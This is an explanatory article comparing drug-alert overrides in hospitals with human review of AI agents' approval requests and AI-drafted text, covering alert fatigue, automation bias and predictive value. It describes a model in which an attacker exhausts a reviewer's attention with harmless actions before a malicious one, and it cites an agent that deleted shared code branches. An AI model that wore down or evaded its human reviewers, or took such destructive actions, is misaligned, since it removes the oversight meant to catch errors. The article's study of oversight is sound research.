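# What medication-alert overrides teach about human review of AI outputs and actions

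## Drug alerts and approval requests: how each works

A medication alert is a warning that clinical software shows a clinician about an order, a drug or a patient. These alerts spread as doctors switched from paper prescriptions to ordering drugs on a computer. Clinicians go ahead with most of the orders that the software warns them about, and researchers have studied this for decades. Going ahead with an order despite an alert is called an override.

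AI systems now interrupt people in a similar way. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task by running commands, editing files or using other software. Before some steps, it may stop and ask a person to allow the action, which is called an approval request. Other AI systems write text, such as a reply to a patient, that a professional has to approve before anyone else sees it. In each case, someone busy with other work has to judge a small item quickly, and most of the items are harmless. Drug alerts are therefore a natural source of evidence on how people will review AI, but the two kinds of interruption are built differently, and some of the differences change what a careless click does.

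### A drug-interaction alert

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) documents one alert system in unusual detail. The system served 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals, and the study covers 2009 to 2011.

A doctor might order trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a urinary infection in a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. This pairing was among the ten most frequent in the overrides that Slight and colleagues sampled. When a doctor entered an order, the software compared the new drug with the medicines on the patient's active list, using about 5,000 interaction rules. The rules came from commercial databases, and a committee at the hospital group had reviewed them and, over the years, cut back those that produced needless warnings. When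 a rule matched, a pop-up showed the type of interaction, often with a suggested response, and a link to more information.

The doctor's options depended on how severe the interaction was. If it was life-threatening (Level 1), the doctor had to drop one of the two drugs to proceed. If it was likely to cause serious injury (Level 2), the doctor could cancel the order or override the alert. Less serious interactions (Level 3) appeared on the screen without interrupting the doctor. Sorting alerts by severity, so that only the most serious interrupt the user, is called tiering.

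Warfarin with this antibiotic was a Level 2 alert. Doctors could cancel the prescription without explanation, but to override the alert they had to pick a reason from a short list: will monitor as recommended, will adjust the dose as recommended, the patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternatives, or "other", which required a typed explanation. The software also let them order follow-up laboratory tests immediately, which for warfarin would be a test of how fast the blood clots.

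The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, which covers 23 studies, lists monitoring, dose adjustment and the patient's earlier tolerance of the drugs among the most common reasons for overriding interaction alerts. A doctor who gives monitoring or dose adjustment as the reason is promising to do something later, and the pop-up closes long before anyone could know whether the doctor did it.

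A reason field doesn't guarantee thought either. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals most often chose the reason "physician approved override", which only repeats that the alert was overridden. Few typed anything, and 68 percent of the typed entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A nominal review is one that leaves a signature, a click or a reason on record without any real examination. Not every override is careless, though. An override is appropriate if experts who later review the patient's record judge it clinically right, and a doctor who overrides the warfarin alert but orders the clotting test may well have made an appropriate one.

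### An approval request from a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When a programmer types a request, such as fixing a bug, the agent reads the code, edits files and runs commands to carry it out. In Manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It runs simple read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without approval.

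Anthropic's documentation shows what the programmer sees when the agent is about to run a project's automated tests. A box contains a plain description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`), a notice that the command requires approval, and a question asking whether to proceed. The programmer has four options, three of which let the command run: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

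When a user answers "don't ask again," Claude Code saves that answer as a rule for later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. The Boston doctors' pop-up had no such option. They could only cancel the current order or override the alert for it.

The two systems also demand extra effort for opposite answers. In Boston, doctors had to give a reason only if they overrode the alert. Claude Code requires no reason for either answer, though on most prompts the user can open a comment field. If the user answers no and adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. In the main conversation, a no without a comment stops the agent's turn. So a user who objects but wants the work to continue has to type something, while a user who agrees only presses a key. In both settings, "dismissal" means clicking past an interruption to continue the work, which is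 an override in the clinic and an approval with an agent.

Vendors differ on which actions require approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a narrower set for Codex, the company's coding agent. In the usual setup, Codex edits files and runs commands in its working folder without asking, within limits that the operating system enforces. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Calls to outside tools labeled "destructive" always need approval. By default, these requests go to the user.

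Many programmers no longer see most of these prompts. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and allows or blocks them in the user's place. This kind of automated check is called an action classifier. However, Anthropic keeps Manual mode as the default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

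### A drafted reply awaiting sign-off

AI-drafted text reaches its reviewer without a warning. Suppose the patient on warfarin writes to the clinic to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A language model linked to the clinic's record system drafts a reply, which waits in the doctor's inbox. The doctor can edit it, discard it and start again, or send it as it stands. Suppose the draft approves a few days of ibuprofen at the normal dose. Most adults could safely be given that advice, but it is bad for this patient because ibuprofen adds to her risk of bleeding.

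To catch the error, the doctor has to remember the warfarin or look it up. Nothing in the draft marks the wrong sentence, and the rest of the reply may be fluent and correct. A drug alert, for all its faults, identifies the hazard. A request to run `npm test` shows the action, but the user has to work out the hazard. The draft identifies neither, so the doctor has to find both the claim that needs checking and the fact that contradicts it.

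### Who proposes and who checks

| Situation | Who proposes | Who checks | Effect of a careless click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alert | The prescriber | Software | The prescriber's own plan stands and the warning goes unheeded |
| Approval request | An AI agent | The agent's user | The machine's plan goes ahead |
| AI-drafted text | A language model | The clinician who signs | The machine's text goes out under the clinician's name |
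| Pharmacist verification | The prescriber | A pharmacist | Another person's plan goes ahead |

A drug alert appears after a prescriber has examined the patient and chosen a drug. If the prescriber carelessly dismisses it, the order still rests on a trained person's judgement. With an approval request, the person is checking a plan that an AI agent proposed, so a careless click approves something that perhaps nobody has examined.

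Inattention and misplaced trust are different failings. Alert fatigue is a loose name for paying less attention to alerts because there are too many or they are too often irrelevant. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes busy workers who become desensitised and ignore critical warnings along with trivial ones. The term covers at least two processes. One is habituation, in which a person responds less to a stimulus because they have met it many times. The other is overload, in which a person has more information than they have the time or attention to sort. Automation bias, by contrast, is accepting a machine's output with too little checking because a machine produced it.

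When a prescriber faces an alert, fatigue leads to an override, while automation bias leads the prescriber to defer to the software and cancel an order that was right for the patient. Because these errors produce different responses, the log at least records whether the prescriber overrode the alert or cancelled the order. With an agent's approval requests, fatigue and automation bias both lead the user to approve, so their effects add up instead of partly offsetting each other. This makes a long run of approvals hard to interpret. The user may have stopped looking, may have looked and deferred to the agent, or may have checked every command properly and found nothing wrong. Researchers can test for real checking with a planted-error test, in which they insert a known error into a reviewer's work and see whether the reviewer catches it.

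In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe both failings in people who approve an agent's actions. These users gradually stop paying attention as they approve prompt after prompt to keep the agent moving, and they are also prone to accept a machine's suggestions when the suggestions are wrong. The paper also describes anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. Prescribers are partly protected from this because they decide on an order before they see the alert, whereas an agent's user often sees the command and the approval request at the same time.

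The pharmacist is a closer clinical counterpart to that user. In many hospitals, a pharmacist verifies a doctor's order before the drug reaches the patient. Pharmacists and people supervising an AI agent both review plans they did not devise, have to reconstruct the reasons from the record, and find most of what they review acceptable. If either approves without checking, any mistake that gets through is someone else's. Studies of how well pharmacists catch errors should therefore be more informative about AI review than studies of prescribers, although the literature on alerts is mostly about prescribers.

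The agent's user reviews actions much as a pharmacist reviews orders, but the two differ in at least one way. The pharmacist has no personal stake in an order going through, while the user asked for the work and wants it finished. Mitchell and colleagues make this double role of requester and reviewer central to their argument. Wanting the work finished makes the user more like the prescriber, who is impatient to get past an alert and see the next patient.

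### Why institutions want a person to approve

The practical argument for human approval is that nobody can test an agent against everything it might do. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers build agents to be flexible, so no one can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, and some mistakes are hard or impossible to undo by the time anyone sees the result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. A reviewer could have stopped the deletion if the agent had needed approval first.

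The other reason is accountability, since a signature or a click identifies someone who can answer for the decision. Concern about liability can also lead developers to keep interruptions that may protect them even if nobody reads them. PSNet reports that medical software developers have been reluctant to remove even unhelpful alerts because they feared being held liable if a patient came to harm without one.

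In the European Union, the expectation is also law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article lists automation bias as something they should be able to stay aware of, but does not mention fatigue from repeated requests. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind set out what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

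Article 14 does not apply yet. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in employment, credit assessment or law enforcement, it was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary coding agent does not, as such, belong to either high-risk group, so its approval requests exist because vendors and their customers want them.

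### How often an interruption is right

Whether people can be expected to read an interruption carefully depends a good deal on how often that kind of interruption points to a real problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drug orders are dangerous. The base rate, the share of all orders that are dangerous, flagged or not, is 1 percent. The software flags 9 of the dangerous orders and 99 of the 990 safe ones.

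Its sensitivity, the share of dangerous orders it flags, is 90 percent. Its specificity, the share of safe orders it leaves alone, is also 90 percent. The 99 needless warnings are false positives. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 9 out of 108, or about 8 percent. A clinician using this software sees eleven needless alerts for every useful one, even though its sensitivity and specificity both seem good.

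The false positive *rate*, which Anthropic reports for its action classifier, is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks. It is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. In the example, the false positive rate is 10 percent, but 92 percent of the alerts are false.

Positive predictive value also depends on what counts as a real problem. The warfarin alert is pharmacologically correct every time it fires, but it is needless when the doctor has already planned the extra clotting test. A researcher who counts an alert as false only when the rule was mistaken will report a much higher positive predictive value than one who asks whether the alert should have changed the order. PSNet uses the second definition when it describes the vast majority of order-entry alerts as clinically inconsequential, meaning that clinicians should ignore most of them.

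Approval requests are less well targeted than either count suggests. An interaction rule fires because someone has linked that pair of drugs to a particular harm. Manual mode stops at `npm test` because it is a shell command outside the read-only set, without anyone having found anything suspicious about that run. The positive predictive value of such a request can hardly exceed the base rate of dangerous actions among the commands that trigger one. Codex's narrower trigger may improve on this, since more of the damage can happen when an action leaves the working folder or reaches the network. But the request still flags a category of action, and a user who reads every one carefully will mostly find nothing wrong.

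## What theory predicts when most interruptions are needless

### From base rate to predictive value

A general formula gives the positive predictive value (PPV) of any alert:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

For the earlier example of 1,000 drug orders, that is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3 percent.

Before any alert, the odds that an order is dangerous are 1 to 99. The rule flags 90 percent of dangerous orders and 10 percent of safe ones, so an alert multiplies the odds by nine, to 1 to 11. For half of all alerts to be right, the rule would have to flag fewer than 1 in 100 safe orders while still flagging 90 percent of dangerous ones. If doctors prescribed more safely, so that only 1 order in 1,000 was dangerous, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts from the same rule would be right.

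Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used this dependence on the base rate to design the experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In every condition, their simulated alarm caught 80 percent of faults and gave a false alarm for 40 percent of good products. They changed only how common the faults were, which moved the alarm's predictive value from 10 percent to 90 percent.

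If an agent asks about every action, its requests don't change the odds that an action is dangerous. Each request gives a person a chance to review the action, but that person has to detect any danger without help from the request.

### When reading is worth the time

A low predictive value doesn't by itself make an interruption worthless. Reading one is worth the effort when

p × c × L > T

where p is the chance that the order or action is dangerous, c is the chance that reading catches the danger and changes the decision, L is the loss if the danger goes through, and T is the cost of the time spent reading.

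Suppose a doctor needs 20 seconds to read a drug alert properly and would catch half of the real problems. If 8.3 percent of alerts flag a real problem, reading them is worthwhile when the harm is worse than losing eight minutes. Serious bleeding is far worse than that, so the doctor should read them. Now suppose a programmer needs 10 seconds to read each request, also catches half of the problems, and faces 1 dangerous action in 1,000. Reading is worthwhile only if the damage would be worse than losing about five and a half hours. A deleted code branch might be that bad, but a botched edit that the programmer can undo would not be.

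The doctor spends time reading the alert, but the patient suffers the loss if a problem is missed, so a doctor who considers only their own interests will skip alerts that are well worth reading. A programmer working alone both spends the time and suffers the loss. The chance of catching the problem, c, also varies a great deal between people. It is near zero for someone who can't follow a shell command, so reading is wasted effort for that person however high the stakes are.

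Nobody knows p, the chance of danger, for a particular interruption before looking at it, so people estimate it from the record of similar interruptions. Skipping that kind of interruption can then be sensible on average and still miss a dangerous case that looks like the rest. A quick glance helps only if the dangerous case differs in a way that a glance can catch.

### Four explanations of a dismissal

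The condition gives two defensible reasons for clicking past an interruption. In reasoned neglect, the person has learned that this kind of interruption is seldom worth reading. In justified trust, the person has good evidence that whoever proposed the order or action is rarely wrong, so p really is low. Overload and habituation don't require either judgement. An overloaded person would read the interruption if there were time, but a habituated person might skip it even with time to spare.

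All four produce a high dismissal rate. They differ in what should happen to speed, to repeated interruptions and to the rare dangerous case.

| Explanation | Speed | Repetition | Rare dangerous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned neglect | Fast for kinds with a poor record, slower when the stakes look high | Attention follows what earlier interruptions proved to be worth | Missed if it looks ordinary, caught if it is visibly costly |
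| Justified trust | Faster as good evidence builds up, slower after an error or a change of model | Attention falls with evidence of good work, not with the number of clicks | Few get through, because few exist |
| Overload | Fast in busy periods, normal in quiet ones | Little effect beyond the added work | Missed mostly when the person is busy |
| Habituation | Faster with each exposure, until nobody could have read the text | Attention falls with each repeat of a similar screen | Missed even when plainly worded, unless the screen looks different |

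These can operate together. A programmer may begin with justified trust, click quickly for good reason, and after some weeks be clicking from habit.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared overload and habituation, which they call desensitization, as explanations for alert fatigue in a study of 112 primary care clinicians. The two call for different remedies. A clinic should cut uninformative alerts or lighten the work if overload is to blame, but retire old alerts or change how they look if the cause is habituation.

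The two are difficult to tell apart. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats of an alert for the same patient within a year as a source of overload, since a repeat seldom gives the clinician new information. Clinicians who received more repeats accepted fewer reminders. But repeats also build a habit, and a clinician who dealt with the matter last month has a sound reason to dismiss the second alert unread. The finding therefore fits three of the four explanations.

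Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) faced a similar difficulty in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of programmers who review code submitted by AI agents. With experience, these reviewers approved more and commented less. Yu and colleagues read the fall in comments as a sign of habituation, because they assume that a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. That assumption is doubtful, since if p falls, inspection is less useful and a reviewer with justified trust should do less of it. Comments could also have fallen because the code improved, which Yu and colleagues accept they can't rule out, as they had no direct measure of code quality.

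A planted-error test would show whether the reviewers still check the agent's work, but not why they had stopped, because a reviewer with excellent reasons for trust would miss the planted error as well. To judge whether that trust is justified, a researcher also needs to know how often the agent's real work is dangerous.

### The habit equation

Habituation has a simple mathematical form. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, took it from research on habit learning and applied it to dismissals of a urinary-catheter alert at a Singapore hospital:

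H(t+1) = H(t) + α(a(t) − H(t))

H is the strength of the habit, from 0 to 1. The term a(t) is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert on occasion t and 0 if the doctor acts on it. The learning rate α sets how far each response moves H towards 1 or 0.

With α = 0.05, a doctor who has never seen the alert starts at H = 0, and the first dismissal raises H to 0.05. The second closes 5 percent of the remaining gap to 1, raising H to 0.0975. After n dismissals in a row, H = 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.51 after 14 dismissals and 0.90 after 45. On this account, an occasional careful response weakens an established habit only slightly. If the doctor acts on one alert after those 45 dismissals, H drops to about 0.86, and eight more dismissals bring it back above 0.90.

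The timing depends heavily on α, which Wang and colleagues assumed rather than estimated, trying three values. H reaches 0.90 after 22 dismissals at α = 0.1 and after 230 at α = 0.01. A programmer who approves 50 requests a day would reach that level within one morning at the higher value and within a working week at the lower one.

A deeper limitation is that H is calculated entirely from past clicks. It is in effect a running dismissal rate that gives recent clicks more weight, so a doctor who carefully reads and correctly dismisses every alert has the same H as one who dismisses them all unread. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced H with the plain share of past dismissals, and they don't claim to have shown that habit causes dismissal. The equation describes how a habit could grow, but evidence that one exists has to come from elsewhere, such as clicks too fast for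 reading, or attention that returns when only the look of the screen changes.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Laboratory studies, unlike hospital records, can fix the share of true alarms in advance. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave people alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

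Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 percent are true, a person who ignores them all is right 75 percent of the time, while a person who responds to a random quarter is right 62.5 percent of the time. Similarly, an override rate close to the share of false alerts doesn't show that a doctor is overriding the right ones. If alerts have a predictive value of 8.3 percent and a doctor overrides a random 92 percent of them, 92 percent of the dangerous orders go through too.

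In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that average response rates can hide how individuals respond. They had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic while an alarm flagged faulty products. The students could not check whether an alarm was true. When half of the alarms or fewer were true, the average response rates looked much like probability matching. But of the 35 students in those conditions, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms, 16 responded to some of them, and 3 responded to nearly all.

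Ignoring the alarms was the better choice under the scoring rule, which gave students two points for a right decision and took away two for a wrong one. When both kinds of error are equally bad, responding is better only if more than half of the alarms are true. If a missed fault were 50 times as bad as a needless response, responding would be better if more than 1 alarm in 51 was true.

The second experiment let 80 students check the underlying data, which took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms after too many false ones, almost disappeared. Even when 90 percent of the alarms were false, students checked most of them. This was more checking than the pay justified, because at that rate a check added about 0.4 points to the expected score, while eight seconds of arithmetic added roughly one point. So people sometimes keep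 responding to interruptions even when it would be reasonable to ignore them.

Making the check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task reduced it more, as overload predicts. When only 10 percent of alarms were true, students now ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90 percent. But the sessions were short and the task was unfamiliar, so students could not have formed a habit over months. Doctors and programmers also rarely have a check that settles the question in eight seconds.

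#### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

An alarm also affects behaviour when it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to hold back when there is no alert. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers only reliance.

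Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge. One group's alarm sounded for all 40 real failures but also gave 32 false alarms. Another group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students with the false-alarm system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect one. They also tracked the target worse while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Missed failures reduced only reliance, meaning students' trust in the alarm's silence. Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms reduced reliance, though they hadn't designed their experiments to detect this.

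Students with the false-alarm system still responded to 93 percent of true alarms but only 35 percent of false ones, so they were using their extra second of response time to check the alarms. This kind of distrust slows people down, which is the opposite of what habituation should do.

The distinction applies imperfectly to approval requests, because an agent that asks about every action gives its user no silence to rely on. If the agent asks about only some actions, as Codex does, this encourages the user to assume that the rest are safe.

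#### Air traffic controllers

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect among professionals. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five control facilities. These alerts warn that two aircraft are about to come too close. Forty-seven percent were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or to respond late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

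This is good evidence that false alarms don't inevitably lead people to neglect alerts, and the condition for when checking is worthwhile suggests why. About half of these alerts were true, compared with one in twelve in the drug example. Controllers were already watching the aircraft, so a check took little effort, and a collision would be catastrophic.

Other air traffic alerts have a much worse record. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91 percent of en-route low-altitude warnings were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false. Wickens and colleagues' finding can't be applied to systems like these because it comes from alerts that were right about half the time.

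### Missing what is rare

So far c, the chance that reading catches a danger, has been fixed. Research on visual search suggests that it falls when dangers are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. These people were looking at every image. Targets are even rarer in screening mammography, where three or four women per 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

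If the same happens with interruptions, a low base rate of real problems makes reading each interruption less worthwhile, because the reader has fewer problems to find and is more likely to miss the ones that are there.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from harmless items. They found no clear difference between novices and professionals. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts in the evidence demanded, so the published average may be too high.

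A searcher who expects few targets makes fewer errors overall by demanding more evidence before reporting one. This is reasonable if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but it's a mistake if a miss is much worse, as it is when the target is a cancer or an action that would delete a database.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. A programmer who approves commands gets similar feedback, because nearly every command runs without visible harm, which confirms that approving it was fine. The programmer gets no such feedback from damage that surfaces weeks later.

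Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention rather than to how people decide. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10 percent or 50 percent of the time. A reminder of the stakes might help a reviewer who demands too much evidence, but a reviewer whose mind has wandered has to be brought back to the task first.

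### Attention as a limited budget

If reviewers' attention runs down with use, each needless request leaves less for later ones that matter. Turan (2026) models this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* for AI agents whose risky actions go to a human reviewer. A language model scores each proposed action for risk, and a threshold determines whether the action runs automatically or goes to the reviewer.

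Turan first assumes that the reviewer is perfect. The penalty is 50 points for letting a disastrous action run, 5 for letting through an action that merely needed approval, and 1 for asking the reviewer about a safe action. With these penalties, asking about almost everything gives the lowest total penalty.

The second step is to let the reviewer tire. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

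r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests. Each further request then lowers the chance by two percentage points, to 60 percent after 45 requests and to a floor of 20 percent after 65.

Turan ran this on 125 proposed actions. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64 percent of the actions to the reviewer and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when the reviewer saw every action. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72 percent to the reviewer and let 22 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 percent when the reviewer saw every action.

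The model also implies that an attacker could tire the reviewer with many harmless actions before attempting a malicious one. When the system sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When it sent 26 percent, the attack had no chance until there were about 100 harmless actions.

More review could make a system less safe, but here, as Turan acknowledges, that result follows from the formula. Turan presents it as a reason to study real reviewers. Nobody fitted the capacity, the slope or the floor to human data. If the capacity were 125 or more, the simulated reviewer would never tire during the test, and the safest policy would be to ask about everything.

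Some of the other assumptions are more troubling than the exact numbers:

- **No recovery.** Attention only runs down. A reviewer who takes a break, or sleeps, comes back exactly as tired, so the model can describe one long session but not a working week.
- **Only the count matters.** A reviewer who finds a danger in most requests tires as fast as one who finds none. Manzey and colleagues found that responses depend strongly on the share of alarms that are true, and the search experiments show rarity itself raising misses.
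- **An unusual mix of actions.** By Turan's own labels, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, or about two thirds. In ordinary coding work the share is presumably tiny.
- **Uncertain labels.** One person decided which actions were dangerous. Three language-model personas, standing in for human reviewers, agreed only moderately about the same actions.

The third-task experiment gives the basic idea some support, since students checked fewer alarms when they had more to do. But they were dividing their attention among several tasks at once, which is different from using it up over a long run of requests. To find the slope that Turan assumed, a researcher would have to plant dangerous actions early and late in real reviewers' sessions and compare how many they caught.

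## Hospital and clinic logs: how often alerts are overridden and whether attention falls

Hospital logs contain millions of responses from working clinicians, often with the time of each click, over months or years, which is long enough for a habit to form. They can't be used to measure how many dangers a tired reviewer misses, because nobody planted known dangers to test the reviewers.

### What an override rate measures

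The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found average override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent across its 23 studies. Rates for a single kind of alert can differ even more. In two studies of intensive care units, clinicians overrode 2.3 percent and 87.1 percent of alerts about prescribing for older patients. Another study found that doctors overrode 94 percent of drug-interaction alerts in an emergency department but 57 percent on general wards.

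A log typically records which rule fired, for which patient, when, and which button the clinician pressed. It doesn't show whether the clinician read the text or phoned the patient the next day. Researchers also differ in what they count as an override. In the clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, a clinician accepted a reminder by clicking "accept" or opening the set of orders it offered. A clinician who ignored the reminder but ordered the recommended test in the usual way would count as overriding it. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied a Seoul hospital where warnings appear under the order line and need no answer. They counted an override whenever the doctor left the order unchanged.

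The override rate also depends on the mix of alerts. Suppose a hospital's software shows 50 alerts of one kind, which doctors override 90 percent of the time, and 50 of another, which they override 50 percent of the time. The overall rate is 70 percent. If the software later shows only 10 of the second kind and still 50 of the first, the overall rate rises to 83 percent, even though doctors override each kind as often as before.

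Long-term trends in override rates are hard to interpret because, over the years, hospitals change their rules and staff, and patients' allergy lists grow. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies in which overrides of drug-allergy alerts became more common. The rate rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013 at two academic medical centres, and from 68.6 percent in 2001 to 81.2 percent in 2006 in the other study. To find out whether attention falls, researchers have to relate clinicians' responses to the number of alerts they have seen.

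### More reminders, lower acceptance

Ancker and colleagues studied 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City, using records from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to give a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4 percent of the reminders.

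Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with acceptance 30 percent lower for each additional reminder. This is a relative fall, so if clinicians with three reminders per visit accepted 20 percent, those with four would accept about 14 percent. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were such repeats.

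These figures compare clinicians with one another and don't follow anyone over time. Clinicians who receive more reminders may have patients for whom the advice is less suitable. Clinicians who received more *drug* alerts per visit accepted more reminders, with a 91 percent higher acceptance rate for each extra drug alert, although overload would be expected to lower acceptance. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they take, explains this result. If so, unmeasured differences could also account for some of the 30 percent.

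They found no effect of workload, which they measured by the number of patients and visits a clinician had in a year. An annual total is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared, since a part-time doctor can have a low total and still work through very busy clinics. Overload should make clinicians neglect alerts during their busy hours, and this comparison couldn't detect that.

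Clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that the acceptance rate had little room to fall. The median clinician received nearly 1,000 a year and accepted 0.0 percent of them. Clinicians accepted an estimated 16 percent fewer drug alerts for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of alerts that were repeats, but this difference could be due to chance.

Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by tracking six newly launched reminders among 46 clinicians. If clinicians were habituating, acceptance should peak early and then decline. This happened with only one reminder, a prompt to give older patients a flu vaccine, and acceptance probably declined because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

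This is weak evidence against rapid habituation to a new reminder. The test included reminders that at least ten clinicians had seen five times each, and five exposures may be too few to form a habit. The median clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. Clinicians may have been dismissing anything with the familiar layout by habit, in which case they would have paid little attention to a new reminder from the start, and the test would have found no decline.

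### Faster clicks on a repeated alert

Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying the Singapore catheter alert, which had a layout unlike the hospital's other alerts, from the day the hospital introduced it. The alert warned of infection risk whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient who had had a catheter for a long time. Doctors could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or click "dismiss". If they dismissed the alert, it came back the next time they opened the record.

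Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors saw the alert a total of 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2 percent of the time. In 72.5 percent of all cases they dismissed it within three seconds, and in 13 percent within one second. Doctors spent an average of 5.90 seconds on the alert the first time they saw it and 2.43 seconds the 60th time.

Habituation would produce this drop, but so would three other things. The alert's text never changed, so a doctor who had read it once only had to recognise it. Giving a reason takes longer than dismissing the alert, so the average time would also fall if doctors dismissed it more often. The group of doctors also changed between the first exposure and the 60th, because the average doctor saw the alert 57 times in all and many never reached a 60th.

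*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) reports similar speeds at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. The researchers timed 1.2 million pop-ups, excluding drug-interaction alerts because those lacked accurate times. Clinicians closed 67 percent of hospital pop-ups and 39 percent of outpatient ones in under three seconds.

During the study, some Duke clinics introduced a pop-up about uncontrolled blood pressure that required clinicians to acknowledge the reading and choose or type an explanation. Clinicians took a median of 10 seconds for the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month onwards. Learning where to click on the form seems to explain this pattern at least as well as gradually ceasing to read, because the time levelled off when it might have kept falling. The Duke researchers accept that they can't rule out faster recognition as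 the reason for quick responses in general.

Reading time is also an unlikely cause of neglect for most of these clinicians. The median clinician saw 12 pop-ups a month and spent less than a minute on them in total. But the load was very uneven, and the 5 percent of clinicians who saw the most pop-ups saw 41 percent of the total.

### Do past dismissals cause later ones?

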